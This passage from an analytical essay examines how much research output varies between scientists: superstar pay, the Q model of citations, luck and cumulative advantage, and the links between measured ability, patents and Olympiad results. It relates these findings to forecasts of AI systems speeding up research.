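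Gabaix and Landier (2008), in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?*, estimate a similar effect among chief executives. In their model, a better executive raises a firm's value by a percentage, which is worth more at a larger firm. Large firms therefore outbid small ones, and the best executives end up running the largest companies. The extra pay for a slightly better executive equals the extra value they bring to the firm that hires them. Fitted to American data, the model implies that replacing the 250th best executive with the best would raise a firm's value by only 0.016 percent, or $80 million for a company worth $500 billion. Yet the best executive earns more than six times as much as the 250th.

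Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay and firm size, assuming that firms pay executives what they are worth. Later data support the link between pay and firm size. In *CEO Pay and Firm Size*, Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat found that average firm value fell 17 percent between 2007 and 2009 while chief executives' pay fell 28 percent, and that both rose by about a fifth over the next two years. Executives' talent presumably did not fall as much as their pay during the financial crisis.

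In *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026), the research organisation Epoch AI applies Rosen's idea to the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. It estimates that star researchers at these companies earn more than ten times as much as most of their colleagues, who earn about a million dollars a year. By its estimate, they perhaps earn over a hundred times as much as a typical postdoctoral researcher. According to the paper, a superstar effect requires that one person's work reach a large market and that quantity be a poor substitute for quality. The first condition clearly holds for someone who improves a model with almost a billion users.

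Perri (2014), in *Substitution and superstars*, points out that Rosen's own model doesn't require the second condition, poor substitution. In that model, total earnings rise steeply with talent because more talented people sell more. Perri needs poor substitution to explain why the wage rate also rises steeply, a case closer to that of salaried researchers.

Epoch AI thinks the second condition holds because computing power limits how many experiments a company can run. In its example, a company can run ten large experiments at a time. A superstar gets useful insights from three of them and a very good researcher from two. Hiring more very good researchers barely helps, because they find the same two insights. If the third insight is worth $50 million, the company can sensibly pay almost $50 million more for the superstar, who is only 50 percent better by this measure.

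Star researchers may be paid highly for reasons other than skill. They often manage teams, and they know the results of expensive experiments that a rival would otherwise have to repeat. Companies that believe they are in a race may also pay more than the work is worth to society. These explanations don't rule out large differences in skill. Epoch AI concedes that if researchers need many skills and these multiply, pay would be heavy-tailed anyway. In the laboratories Shockley studied, by contrast, pay understated the differences in output, since the best researchers earned perhaps 50 to 100 percent more than average while publishing ten times as much.

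Prizes exaggerate small differences because they reward rank. Usain Bolt won the 100 metres at the 2012 Olympics by 0.12 seconds, a little over 1 percent of his time. Credit for a discovery works in much the same way. Suppose two laboratories compete for a series of discoveries. One takes 95 weeks on average and the other 100, each with a standard deviation of 5 weeks. The faster laboratory finishes first 76 percent of the time, so historians would credit it with about three times as many discoveries, even though it is only 5 percent faster. The field would have had most of those discoveries a few weeks later without it.

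Epoch AI applies this argument to the intelligence explosion, a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the research that improves them. If a hundredfold pay gap reflected a hundredfold gap in quality, simulating a top researcher might accelerate progress far more than simulating an average one. The choice would matter much less if the gap were mostly a superstar effect. The article's author doubts that people who expect an intelligence explosion rely heavily on this point.

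### When experiments are scarce

A small advantage in skill can make a large difference to research. Suppose a scientist has 100 ideas, can test only one, and picks the one that looks best. If the ideas' true values and the scientist's impressions of them both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.5, the chosen idea will on average be 1.25 standard deviations (SD) better than a typical one. With 1,000 ideas, this rises to 1.62 SD. Raising the correlation to 0.65 with the original 100 ideas gives 1.63 SD, so a 30 percent higher correlation improves the result about as much as having ten times as many ideas.

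This calculation suggests that a machine with better judgement would be more useful than one that generates more ideas. It also suggests that a million copies of a mediocre researcher might add little, especially if they all have the same opinions about what to try. But the number of experiments limits what good judgement can achieve too. In Epoch AI's example, a machine with perfect judgement would get ten insights from ten experiments, five times as many as the very good researcher and a little over three times as many as the superstar. To get more, it would have to learn more from each experiment or find a way to run more experiments with the same resources.

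## How much is lasting ability, luck or cumulative advantage

The shape of the output curve can't show whether the most productive scientists are talented, lucky or privileged. Following the same scientists for decades helps distinguish talent from luck, because a scientist who was merely lucky should fall back towards the average. Separating talent from privilege is harder, because both can last a whole career.

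### The Q model

Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, studied the 2,887 physicists whose citation shares appeared earlier and asked when each had published their most cited paper. It was usually in the first 20 years of their career. The timing looked the same when the researchers shuffled the citation counts among each physicist's papers and kept the dates fixed, so it depended only on when physicists published most. Each paper in a physicist's career was equally likely to be the most cited, whether it came first, last or in between. Sinatra and colleagues call this the random-impact rule, and it also held in six other disciplines. For example, Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won one for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

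The rule concerns timing, so it doesn't imply that all physicists are equally likely to write a great paper. Sinatra and colleagues tested that idea with a model in which every paper is a draw from the same lottery and people differ only in how many papers they write. The model could not reproduce how citations to the best paper rise with the number of papers, or how they relate to citations of the same person's other work. They replaced it with the Q model:

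c = Q × p

In this model c = Qp, where c is a paper's citations, Q is a constant for each scientist, and p is drawn at random from a distribution that is the same for everyone. Both Q and p are log-normal. Since log c = log Q + log p, averaging the logarithms of a scientist's citation counts and subtracting the average of log p gives log Q. One famous paper barely changes that average. Three physicists with about 100 papers each had Qs of 10, 3.3 and 1.5.

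The fitted variance is 0.93 for log p and 0.21 for log Q, so luck accounts for 82 percent of the variance in a single paper's log citations. A physicist at the 99th percentile of Q gets about 2.9 times as many citations per paper as the median physicist. But if we pick one paper by each at random, the median physicist's paper will have more citations 22 percent of the time.

Over a career, most of this luck averages out. For a physicist with 28 papers, the median number in the model, I estimate the random draws of p contribute only about 7 percent of the variance in log total citations. The rest comes from differences in Q and in the number of papers. Luck that affects a whole career, such as having a good first supervisor, would be counted in Q and the number of papers, not in p.

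A higher Q also raises the citations of a scientist's best paper more than writing extra papers does. Someone with a Q of about 1.2 has to write 100 papers to expect one with 30 citations, while someone with a Q of 10 who writes 100 papers can expect a best paper with 250. By the fitted numbers, writing 10,000 papers instead of 100 multiplies the citations of the best one by a little under four, and having a Q 3 SD above the median does the same with no extra papers. If the model held that far outside its data, many copies of an ordinary researcher would be a poor substitute for a better one in making the largest discoveries.

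Early Q predicts later success fairly well. Sinatra and colleagues estimated Q from scientists' first 20 papers and used it to forecast their h-index, the largest number h such that h of their papers have at least h citations each. For 71 percent of scientists, the h-index at 40 papers was within 2 standard deviations of the forecast. When the forecast used the first 50 papers, 81 percent were within that range at 70 papers. Both figures should be about 95 percent if the model's error bars were right, so careers are less predictable than the model implies. Even so, ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, h-index or number of papers. Daniel and Todd likewise conclude that past citations predict later citations and awards.

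### What a lasting Q might measure

To test whether Q is constant, Sinatra and colleagues compared estimates of it from the first and second halves of 823 careers with at least 50 papers. In 95.1 percent of them, the two estimates differed by no more than chance would explain. But the test can't detect moderate changes. With 25 papers in each half, chance alone makes the estimates differ by a factor of more than 1.7 about one time in twenty, so the test would often miss a 50 percent rise in a physicist's true Q.

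Even a perfectly constant Q might not measure ability, because the mathematics would be the same whatever made Q differ between scientists. If papers in one branch of physics attract twice as many citations as papers in another, a physicist who stays in the first branch has twice the Q of an equally able physicist in the second. A career at a famous university, or in a large network of people who cite each other, could also raise Q. Sinatra and colleagues found that leaving out any one collaborator changed Q little, and their results held when they divided credit among coauthors. They didn't find a simple explanation for why Q differs, and they list education, institution, gender and the size of the research community among the possible causes.

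In *Success and luck in creative careers*, Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra (2019) applied the model to 28 kinds of career in film, music, books and science. They defined luck's share as the variance of log p divided by the variance of log impact. In science, this share ranged from 0.517 in theoretical computer science to 0.555 in space science and astronomy.

These shares are far below the 82 percent for the physicists. One likely reason is selection, since the physicists had all published for at least 20 years, while Janosov and colleagues required only ten papers, so their sample probably includes a wider range of people. Janosov and colleagues also used broad categories, so differences in citation habits between specialties within chemistry or biology would count towards Q. The share of luck depends on which group of scientists is studied.

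Their film data show how easily Q can reflect a director's circumstances. Christopher Nolan has the highest Q of any director, at 1,719. Michael Curtiz, who directed *Casablanca* and died in 1962, has a Q of 4.8. Janosov and colleagues treat Curtiz as someone who got lucky once, but they measure a film's impact by how many people have rated it on an internet database. This gives a large and lasting advantage to directors who were working when those people were going to the cinema.

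*Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, a reply to Janosov and colleagues, makes a broader objection. *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality* (2020) accepts for the moment that they have separated luck from a personal factor, but points out that popularity correlates only weakly with quality, so a high Q may mean more popular work and not better work. Their own supplementary material supports this for films and books, where average ratings do not correlate well with the number of ratings. (Their main text says the opposite.)

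Citations may have a similar problem. Studies of how misprints spread suggest that scientists copy about 80 percent of their citations from other papers' reference lists. Copying favours papers that already have citations, so chance can make a paper famous. The original copying model couldn't explain why some scientists repeatedly write highly cited papers, but *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) argues that an extended version could.

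According to *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017), the Q model explains differences between scientists but not how one scientist's impact varies over time. If good papers come in clusters, luck averages out more slowly than I assumed above.

### How success can produce more success

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1968 that eminent scientists get more recognition than unknown ones for the same contribution, which he called the Matthew effect after a passage in the Gospel of Matthew. He also thought that recognition brings scientists better students and equipment, which improve their later work. To show how arbitrary recognition can be, he used the example of the French Academy, which has only 40 seats, so anyone who deserved a 41st got none of the prestige. Derek de Solla Price, who proposed the square-root rule, later turned cumulative advantage into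 a mathematical model in which each success makes the next more likely.

Suppose two equally able scientists have one grant each, and each one's chance of winning the next grant equals their share of the grants so far. After many grants, every possible split is equally likely, so half the time one scientist has at least three times as many as the other. The split changes a lot at first and then settles, so someone comparing the middle of these careers with the end would find a stable difference and might mistake it for a difference in talent.

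Sinatra and colleagues found that papers published before and after a scientist's most cited paper had about the same average citations. If fame strongly increased citations to each new paper, the later papers should have done better. This is evidence against a large Matthew effect on citations per paper, but it isn't decisive. They counted citations over ten years, so new fame could also have helped papers published a few years before the breakthrough.

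Cumulative advantage is a more plausible explanation for the number of papers scientists publish. Among the Brazilian fellowship holders, Frota and colleagues found greater inequality in publications in groups with longer careers. Their data fit better with productive researchers attracting coauthors than with coauthors making researchers productive, although they did not estimate a causal effect. In *Methods for measuring the citations and productivity of scientists across time*, Petersen, Wang and Stanley (2009) inferred a Matthew effect from the intervals between an author's successive papers in six leading journals. Both patterns could also arise without any effect of reputation if some scientists learn faster than their colleagues.

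Chance alone can produce a log-normal distribution, without a Matthew effect or differences in talent. Ruocco and colleagues made a similar argument in 2017, attributing the distribution of publication indicators to random factors that multiply under pressure to publish. For example, suppose identical scientists each have their visibility multiplied every year by an independent random factor whose logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.2. After 25 years, the standard deviation of log visibility is 0.2 × √25, or 1, and the top 1 percent of scientists have 9 percent of the total visibility.

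### The talent-against-luck simulation

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulated 1,000 people over 40 years. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and an SD of 0.1, and everyone starts with 10 units of capital, which represents success. Lucky and unlucky events move around at random. An unlucky event halves a person's capital, and a lucky one doubles it with a probability equal to the person's talent.

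In one run, the 20 most successful people ended up with 44 percent of the capital. The most successful person had a talent of 0.61 and finished with 2,560 units, while the most talented person, at 0.89, finished with less than one unit. Over 100 runs, the highest total was 40,960 units, reached by someone of almost exactly average talent whose capital had doubled 12 times.

The simulation produces these results because it gives talent little effect. On average, a lucky event multiplies the capital of someone with a talent of 0.6 by 1.6, and the capital of someone with perfect talent by 2. Perfect talent therefore yields only 25 percent more capital per lucky event, and it gives no protection against bad luck. Pluchino and colleagues also count having an innovative idea as a lucky event, which happens to everyone at the same rate whatever their talent. This leaves out much of what people usually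 mean by ability in research.

They also overstate what the simulation shows. Over 10,000 runs, the winners' talent followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and an SD of 0.09, and they take this as proof that luck matters more than talent at the top. But highly talented winners are rare partly because highly talented people are rare. Dividing the winners' curve by the number of people at each level of talent shows that someone at 0.8 is about 3.3 times as likely to finish first as someone at 0.6. The most talented people also finished with an average of 63 units of capital, against 33 for people of middling talent.

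The simulation shows that a heavy tail can arise when talent is narrowly distributed and has limited effects. It can't show that science works this way, because Pluchino and colleagues chose its rules rather than estimating them from data on real careers.

### Comparing scientists of equal ability

A better test compares equally able scientists whose luck differed. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) does this with applicants for a €250,000 Dutch grant for recent PhD graduates, comparing those who scored just above the cut-off for winning with those who scored just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so later differences between them are probably effects of the grant.

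| | Just missed the grant | Just won it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applied for the mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won the mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor 10 to 16 years later | 19% | 28% |

Eight years later, applicants who had narrowly won the grant had received about €180,000 more in later research funding than those who had narrowly lost, not counting the original grant. This gap owed little or nothing to ability, yet it was 40 percent as large as the gap of about €450,000 between the best and worst applicants. Part of the €180,000 gap arose because losers stopped applying.

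Yet Bol and colleagues found no jump at the cut-off in publications, citations or h-index, even though the grant brought more money and better positions. This makes it harder to attribute the heavy tail in output to early funding. However, the study tested the effect of only one grant, and a scientist who has won ten may have a laboratory that nobody else can match.

A larger replication suggests that the effect of early funding is weaker. *The Matthew effect and early-career setbacks in research funding*, an unrevised preprint that eLife published with reviews, covers 14 programmes from six funders. Among applicants near the funding cutoff, 20 percent of those who got early funding later won a larger grant, compared with 18 percent of those who didn't. A gap that large would arise by chance about 9 percent of the time. The preprint's broader statistical model does support a Matthew effect,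 mainly because funded researchers apply again more often, with no reliable sign that reviewers score them higher. Citation impact after the first application was about the same in both groups near the cutoff.

In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2012) tried to separate the effect of reputation from that of money by studying biomedical scientists who became investigators of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a prestigious and well-funded appointment. They looked only at articles published before the appointment, whose quality it could not have changed. They paired each article with a very similar one by a scientist who had been a close contender, choosing pairs with nearly identical citation trends before the appointment. If the new investigator's article then received more citations than its match, the likely cause was status.

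The effect was small and short-lived. The Scientist reports that articles published just before the appointment got 12 percent more citations than expected, in a comparison of more than 3,600 papers by 424 investigators. The gain was larger where readers had less information to judge by, for example when the article was in a new area or a minor journal, or when the scientist was less well known. Azoulay and colleagues also found that the effect looked much larger if they controlled for the quality of the scientist but not of the article. Many studies of status may therefore have attributed citations to reputation that were due to the quality of the work.

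A 12 percent gain is about a quarter of the SD of Q among Sinatra's physicists. Ten such gains would multiply to a factor of 3.1, but scientists are unlikely to gain that much this way because the effect shrinks as they become better known. Both the winners and the contenders had already had years of recognition by then. Neither the grant studies nor the appointment study tests the effect of advantages that people have before their first application, such as a famous doctoral supervisor or a place in a growing field.

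### What remains for ability

How much of a scientist's record is lasting matters most at the extremes. With the σ of 1.3 from the survey of American professors, a researcher 3 SD above the median in log output over some period produced e^(3 × 1.3), or about 49 times as much as the median. If half the variance in log output is lasting and the other half is luck, drawn afresh each period, the best prediction for the researcher's next log output is only half as far above the median. Their typical output would then be e^1.95, or about 7 times the median, even though the researcher is no worse than before. This drop is an example of regression to the mean. People with such extreme results have usually had both unusually high lasting productivity and unusually good luck, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next period.

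| Lasting share of the variance in log output | Typical output in the next period |
| --- | --- |
| 25% | 2.7 times the median |
| 50% | 7 times |
| 75% | 19 times |
| 90% | 33 times |

The Q model suggests that lasting differences between scientists explain a small share of the variation among single papers and a large share among whole careers. Either way, that share is an upper limit on the contribution of stable ability, because lasting differences also include field, institution and accumulated resources. For the same reason, the 46 percent of the variance in professors' log output that Bertolotti and colleagues attributed to productivity is an upper limit too.

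If half the variance is lasting and half of that lasting part is due to ability, then 1 SD of ability multiplies output by about 1.9, and 3 SD by about 7. Attributing all the variance to ability would give 3.7 and 49. The one-half shares are my assumptions, but any plausible values considerably reduce the apparent returns to ability. The tests of status and funding found small or no effects on citations and output, so they give no reason to reduce those returns to zero.

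Extra ability could still raise output substantially even if differences in ability explain only a small share of the variance in output among scientists. Among professional basketball players, height may explain little of who scores most, because nearly everyone is tall. Physicists who publish for 20 years have survived many rounds of selection, and most of their peers who lacked the ability have left. An AI system's ability might differ from that of all these physicists by far more than theirs differs from one another's. To learn how steeply output rises with ability, we need a measure of ability that doesn't come from output.

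## Whether measured intelligence predicts exceptional research and invention

Psychologists and economists have matched people's scores on ability tests from childhood or adolescence with their patents, papers and prizes decades later. Because people took the tests before they had produced any research, success can't have influenced the scores. Some of the results concern who becomes a researcher or inventor, and others concern how much researchers produce. The argument about AI depends mainly on the latter.

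### From a correlation to a slope

Let z be a researcher's ability, in SD above the average researcher, and let ρ be the correlation between ability and log output. With σ again as the SD of log output, the best straight-line prediction is

log output = average + ρσz

because the slope of such a line is the correlation times the SD of the thing predicted, divided by the SD of the predictor, which is 1 here. One more SD of ability adds ρσ to log output, so it multiplies typical output by e^(ρσ). The table uses the σ of 1.3 from the survey of American professors.

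| ρ | Share of variance explained | Effect of 1 SD of ability | Effect of 3 SD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1% | 1.14 times the output | 1.5 times |
| 0.2 | 4% | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.9 | 7 |
| 1 | 100% | 3.7 | 49 |

A correlation of 0.2 between intelligence and output explains only 4 percent of the variance, but a researcher 3 SD above average in intelligence typically produces more than twice as much as an average one. This estimate assumes that each additional SD multiplies output by the same factor. People who believe that extra ability stops mattering above some threshold reject that assumption.

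### Differences within the top 1 percent

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed thousands of Americans who took the SAT, a university entrance exam, before they turned 13. The exam is meant for 17-year-olds, so it spreads out the scores of gifted children who would all get nearly full marks on a test for their own age.

*Ability Differences Among People Who Have Commensurate Degrees Matter for Scientific Creativity* (Park, Lubinski and Benbow, 2008) tracked 1,586 people who had been in the top 1 percent for ability for more than 25 years. Among those with the same highest degree, the share with at least one patent or scientific publication rose with their maths score at 13. Comparing people with the same degree matters because high scorers also get more education. The average score was 547 for those who stopped at a bachelor's degree and 593 for those who earned a doctorate.

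In an earlier follow-up of 1,996 members, the top quarter of the top 1 percent did substantially better than the bottom quarter on more than 90 percent of 37 educational measures. If ability follows a bell curve, these quarters average about 3.1 and 2.4 SD above the general population mean, a gap of only 11 IQ points.

The pattern continues among even higher scorers. Duke Today (2016) describes a study of 259 people who had scored in the top 0.01 percent for their age. Of these, 37 percent earned doctorates. Daniel and Todd report that people in this range had achieved at least as much by age 40 as members of the top 1 percent had by age 50.

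But the criterion "at least one patent or publication" counts someone with one paper the same as someone with 300. Only about 11 percent of the 1,586 people had a peer-reviewed publication in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, so the comparison is mostly between people who did some research and people who did none.

A related study, quoted by Wash Park Prophet (2013), also measured spatial ability. SAT scores accounted for 10.8 percent of the variance "among" patents and three classes of publication, and spatial ability accounted for another 7.6 percent. In a comment on the same blog, the physicist Steve Hsu takes the SAT figure as the share of variance in research success, which would make the correlation ρ about 0.33. But the wording suggests that the scores helped predict which kind of achievement a person had. On either reading, the SAT evidently misses some abilities that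 matter for research.

### Mathematical Olympiads

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students, with six problems worth seven points each. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed all 4,710 people who took part between 1981 and 2000, and counted their publications and citations up to 2015. They compared participants from the same country and year. The average score was 16, with an SD of 11.3.

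Each extra point was associated with a 1 percentage point higher chance of earning a maths PhD, 2.6 percent more publications and 4.3 percent more citations. A score one standard deviation higher therefore corresponds to about 1.3 times the publications and 1.6 times the citations. The publication and citation figures reflect both whether participants entered research and how much they produced, because they include the 78 percent who never got a maths PhD.

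In an earlier draft of the study, each additional point was still associated with 2.4 percent more publications and 4.0 percent more citations among the roughly 1,030 participants who earned a maths PhD. The score therefore predicts output among these mathematicians almost as well as among all participants.

A medal might cause later success by impressing universities. Agarwal and Gaule's *Online Appendix* (2020) tests this by comparing people just above and just below the medal cut-offs. A better medal raised citations by an estimated 1 percent, with a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Medals are therefore unlikely to explain most of the relation between scores and later success, though they could explain some of it. Points on the two hardest problems were also a better predictor of earning a PhD than points on the other four.

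The differences are largest for the rarest achievements. The Fields Medal is the most prestigious prize in mathematics, and Olympiad gold medallists with maths PhDs were 50 times as likely to win it as PhD graduates of the top ten departments. That ratio is imprecise, since fewer than ten of the 4,710 Olympiad participants won a Fields Medal. The prize also has an age limit of 40, which favours people who start early.

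*Finding Young Einsteins* (Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, 2024) used a broader list of 126 scientific prizes. One in 56 gold medallists from the mathematical Olympiad had won at least one, compared with about one in 150 silver medallists and one in 862 graduates of Caltech, the most successful university on this measure. Participants in the chemistry Olympiad had won only one of these prizes, and those in the biology Olympiad had won none. The biology contest's late start, in 1990, may help explain this, but the chemistry contest began in 1968. Most of the evidence therefore comes from mathematics, where research needs little equipment and is more like the test. However, mathematical Olympians had also won 11 prizes outside mathematics, more than physics Olympians had won in all fields.

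Some mathematicians doubt that contests measure research ability. Goro Shimura, quoted in *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and "Genius"*, dismisses many exam problems as artificial and dependent on clever tricks. Agarwal and Gaule add that contest problems are known to have solutions, and that contestants have little time and no access to books or colleagues. If contests are therefore a noisy measure of research ability, that ability may predict output better than contest scores do.

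Circumstances also mattered. Participants from low-income countries later had about 29 percent fewer publications and 43 percent fewer citations than participants from rich countries with the same score. (Agarwal and Gaule report 34 and 56 percent, but those are differences in logarithms.) Coming from a low-income country was associated with as large a loss as scoring 12 points lower, which is more than 1 SD.

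### Who becomes an inventor

Most Finnish men take an intelligence test at about 20, when they begin military service. *The Social Origins of Inventors* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues, 2017) matched the scores of 352,668 men born between 1961 and 1984 with European patent applications. It used the scores for visual and spatial reasoning, because schooling seems to affect them least.

A reported 0.9 percent of the men became inventors, but the count of 4,754 inventors would be 1.3 percent. The table shows how much each of several advantages added to a man's chance of becoming an inventor, after adjusting for the other advantages and his parents' occupations.

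| Advantage | Compared with | Added chance of inventing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IQ in the top 5 percent | Fourth-lowest tenth | 3.5 percentage points |
| IQ in the next 5 percent | Fourth-lowest tenth | 2.4 |
| Father with a PhD | Father with basic schooling | 2.8 |
| Father's income in the top 5 percent | Lowest fifth | 0.7 |

Having a father in the top 5 percent by income added 0.7 points with adjustments for IQ and for parents' education and occupation, and 2.5 points without them. IQ still had an effect when Aghion and colleagues compared brothers close in age, so the effect doesn't come only from growing up in a favoured family.

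According to an excerpt in Marginal Revolution's *The social origins of inventors* (2017), IQ accounts for 66 percent of the variation explained by a model of who becomes an inventor, and parental education for 16 percent. But the model explains very little of the total variation, and the published effects imply that IQ accounts for roughly 1 percent of it.

That 1 percent is low partly because inventing is rare. In the Finnish data, 19 percent of inventors came from the top 5 percent by IQ. If people's propensity to invent follows a bell curve and only those above a high threshold become inventors, a correlation of about 0.3 between IQ and that propensity would produce that share, before any adjustment for family background.

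A preliminary version, Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues' *Living the American Dream in Finland* (2016), attributes 81.7 percent of the explained variation to a man's own education and only 16.8 percent to his IQ. This is compatible with the 66 percent figure because a high IQ helps people get a degree in engineering, so when the model includes education, part of IQ's effect is counted as an effect of education.

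Alex Bell, Raj Chetty and colleagues linked US patents to maths scores from third grade, when children are about eight. Agarwal and Gaule report that Bell and colleagues found a correlation between these scores and later patenting. They also found that children from the richest 1 percent of families were ten times as likely to become inventors as children from below-median families, and that children born in Massachusetts were five times as likely as those born in Alabama. The gap between rich and poor remained among children with similar scores, so differences in early ability do not explain it.

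In Finland, too, a high IQ increased a man's chance of becoming an inventor by more if his father was richer. If ability helps more in good surroundings, its average effect across the whole population understates how much extra ability helps someone with a good education and a well-equipped laboratory. The Finnish and American results only cover whether someone has any patent at all, so they don't show whether abler inventors have more patents or better ones.

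### The threshold claim

Many people believe that intelligence stops mattering above an IQ of about 120, an idea that the writer Malcolm Gladwell popularised. About 9 percent of people score 120 or higher.

The studies above contradict this claim. The precocious youth were all in the top 1 percent, with IQs of 135 or more, and their achievements still rose with their scores. In Finland, men in the top 5 percent have an average IQ of about 131 and those in the next 5 percent about 122, yet the top group was clearly more likely to invent. In mathematics, output rose with the score even among people with PhDs.

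Returns to intelligence may still shrink above some level without disappearing. The upward bend in the Finnish curve at high IQs does not rule this out, because the chance of passing a high threshold rises at an increasing rate even when each IQ point adds the same amount to the underlying propensity.

Marc Keuschnigg and colleagues published a better-supported challenge in 2023. They compared the wages of about 59,000 Swedish men with their scores on a military intelligence test. Average ability rose with wages up to about €60,000 a year and then levelled off at around 1 SD above the mean. The top 1 percent of earners scored slightly lower than the men just below them in wages. Daniel and Todd cite a similar result that the median chief executive of a large Swedish company is in the top 17 percent for cognitive ability, also about 1 SD above the mean.

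This plateau concerns the average ability of people with a given wage, whereas the threshold claim concerns the average success of people with a given ability. The first can level off even if the second keeps rising. Suppose that each SD of ability raises pay by 20 percent at every level, but one person in 1,000 gets rich by luck alone. Nearly all of the top 0.1 percent of earners will be lucky people of average ability, even though more ability still raises pay by the same percentage. 80,000 Hours' *How much do people differ in productivity?* makes the same point for a case where output is the sum of intelligence and heavy-tailed luck.

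The Swedish plateau is therefore weak evidence that the returns to ability run out, and much better evidence that the highest-paid people aren't the most able. If the same is true of research, we can learn little from the output of the top 1 percent of scientists about what extra intelligence would achieve. But pay is a poor guide to research output, and the evidence on pay is mixed. Daniel and Todd cite a study of 617 people with IQs above 135, among whom a higher IQ was still associated with higher lifetime earnings.

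### Range restriction

Studies of working scientists have found much weaker relations. In 1966, Alan Bayer and John Folger compared biochemists' IQ scores with citations to their work and found a correlation close to zero. The usual reply is range restriction, which means that a correlation shrinks when everyone in the sample has a similar level of ability. If the SD of ability in the sample is a fraction u of its value in the whole population, and selection depends only on ability, the correlation falls from ρ to

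ρu / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²u²)

For example, suppose the correlation in the whole population is 0.5. It would be 0.28 among scientists with half the usual spread of ability, and 0.18 within the top 1 percent, where the spread is 31 percent of the usual one. The slope is the same in all three groups, so an extra IQ point is worth just as much in each.

Range restriction alone can't explain a near-zero correlation if the true relation is strong. In a sample of 200 scientists, chance typically moves a correlation by about 0.07, so a correlation of 0.28 would be easy to detect. Ordinary errors in IQ tests would reduce it only to about 0.23. But a correlation of 0.2 in the whole population would fall to about 0.1 among the scientists, which could easily go undetected in a sample of this size.

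Scientists are also selected for traits other than ability, which affects the slope relating ability to output as well. Suppose that log output is the sum of ability and persistence, which are independent and vary equally, and that only the 10 percent of people with the highest sum become scientists. Less able people then have to be unusually persistent to become scientists. Among scientists, an extra unit of ability therefore appears to add only 29 percent as much to log output as it does in the whole population. The usual correction for range restriction doesn't remove this bias. Ability could therefore have a substantial effect on output even if the two are only weakly correlated among working scientists.

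Statistical corrections can greatly change the estimated correlation between general mental ability and job performance. Daniel and Todd describe two reviews of ordinary jobs, based on broadly the same data, with estimates of 0.51 and 0.22. The reviews differ in how they correct for range restriction and unreliable measurement.

A corrected correlation can also lead to overestimates. It applies to the general population, where 1 SD of ability is 15 IQ points, but forecasters measure AI systems in SDs among researchers. Suppose professors' IQs have an SD of 10 points and correlate at 0.2 with log output. With σ = 1.3, 10 extra IQ points then multiply output by 1.3, and 15 points multiply it by about 1.5. Both multipliers come from the same slope, but using the larger one for 1 SD among researchers would overstate the effect, because that SD is only 10 points.

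### What value of ρ the evidence supports

Nobody has tested the ability of the professors whose survey supplied the σ of 1.3, so ρ has to come from other groups.

| Group | Outcome | Correlation with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Olympiad participants | Getting a PhD, publications, citations | about 0.28 |
| Finnish men | Propensity to invent | about 0.3 |
| Workers in ordinary jobs | Job performance | 0.22 to 0.51 |
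| Working biochemists | Citations | about 0 |

The Olympiad figure comes from the earlier draft, in which scores alone explained about 8 percent of the variation in each outcome. These results support a ρ of roughly 0.2 to 0.35 for measured ability, which means 1 SD more ability multiplies typical output by 1.3 to 1.6. The results for biochemists are a reason to consider lower values. None of the studies of researchers or inventors gives a figure as high as 0.5.

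The correlation with the abilities that research requires could be higher, because the tests miss some of them, probably including research taste. If a test captures half the variance in the relevant ability, a measured correlation of 0.3 implies a true one of 0.42, and 1 SD of the ability multiplies output by about 1.7. The tests also miss traits that have little to do with intelligence. Daniel and Todd cite a study of 568 biologists, chemists and physicists in which commitment to work correlated with the number of publications, and originality with citations.

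### Correlation and causal effect

Even if we knew ρ exactly, we couldn't infer from it how much more someone would produce if only their ability increased, because ρ describes how output differs between people of different ability. Educated parents may raise both a child's test scores and their chances of a research career, which would make the causal effect smaller than the correlation suggests. The Finnish comparison of brothers reduces this problem for invention, but it doesn't account for differences between brothers in schooling or health.

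Some of the benefit of a high score also comes from better universities and colleagues, which the definition of returns to intelligence holds fixed. The earlier Olympiad draft gives a rough estimate of this share. Among participants with a maths PhD, each extra point went with 4.0 percent more citations, but this fell by about 30 percent, to 2.8 percent, when comparing people who had competed in the same year and earned their PhDs at the same university. Deducting the full 30 percent may be too much, because the best departments also select for mathematical ability that the contest doesn't measure.

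Because people compete for jobs, raising one person's ability may also affect research output differently from raising everyone's. A student with a higher score may win a professorship that would otherwise have gone to someone nearly as good, and then publish far more than the person who missed out. If every student became 1 SD more able, the number of professorships would not increase.

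## What the arrival or loss of a leading researcher changes

A scientist's record lists the discoveries they made first, but the field gains only the years in which it would otherwise have lacked them. Suppose one chemist makes ten discoveries, each two years before a rival would have, and another makes a single, equally useful discovery forty years early. The first chemist has ten times as many discoveries but gave the field a total of 20 extra years of use, compared with 40 from the second.

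A scientist's list of papers can also leave out their effects on other researchers. They may help the field by giving colleagues good ideas, or hold it back if their reputation keeps newcomers away. To measure such effects, economists have studied what happened when leading researchers died, lost their posts or emigrated for reasons unrelated to how the research was going.

### The argument from Einstein

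Some people who expect a sudden jump in AI capability cite Albert Einstein as evidence. In 1905, while working full-time at the Swiss patent office, he proposed that light comes in discrete quanta, explained Brownian motion (the jitter of tiny particles in a liquid), and published special relativity and the equation E = mc². Ten years later he completed general relativity. He was so far ahead that most physicists resisted light quanta for years. Robert Millikan's experiments on how light knocks electrons out of metal confirmed Einstein's predictions, but Millikan insisted that the theory behind them had no sound basis.

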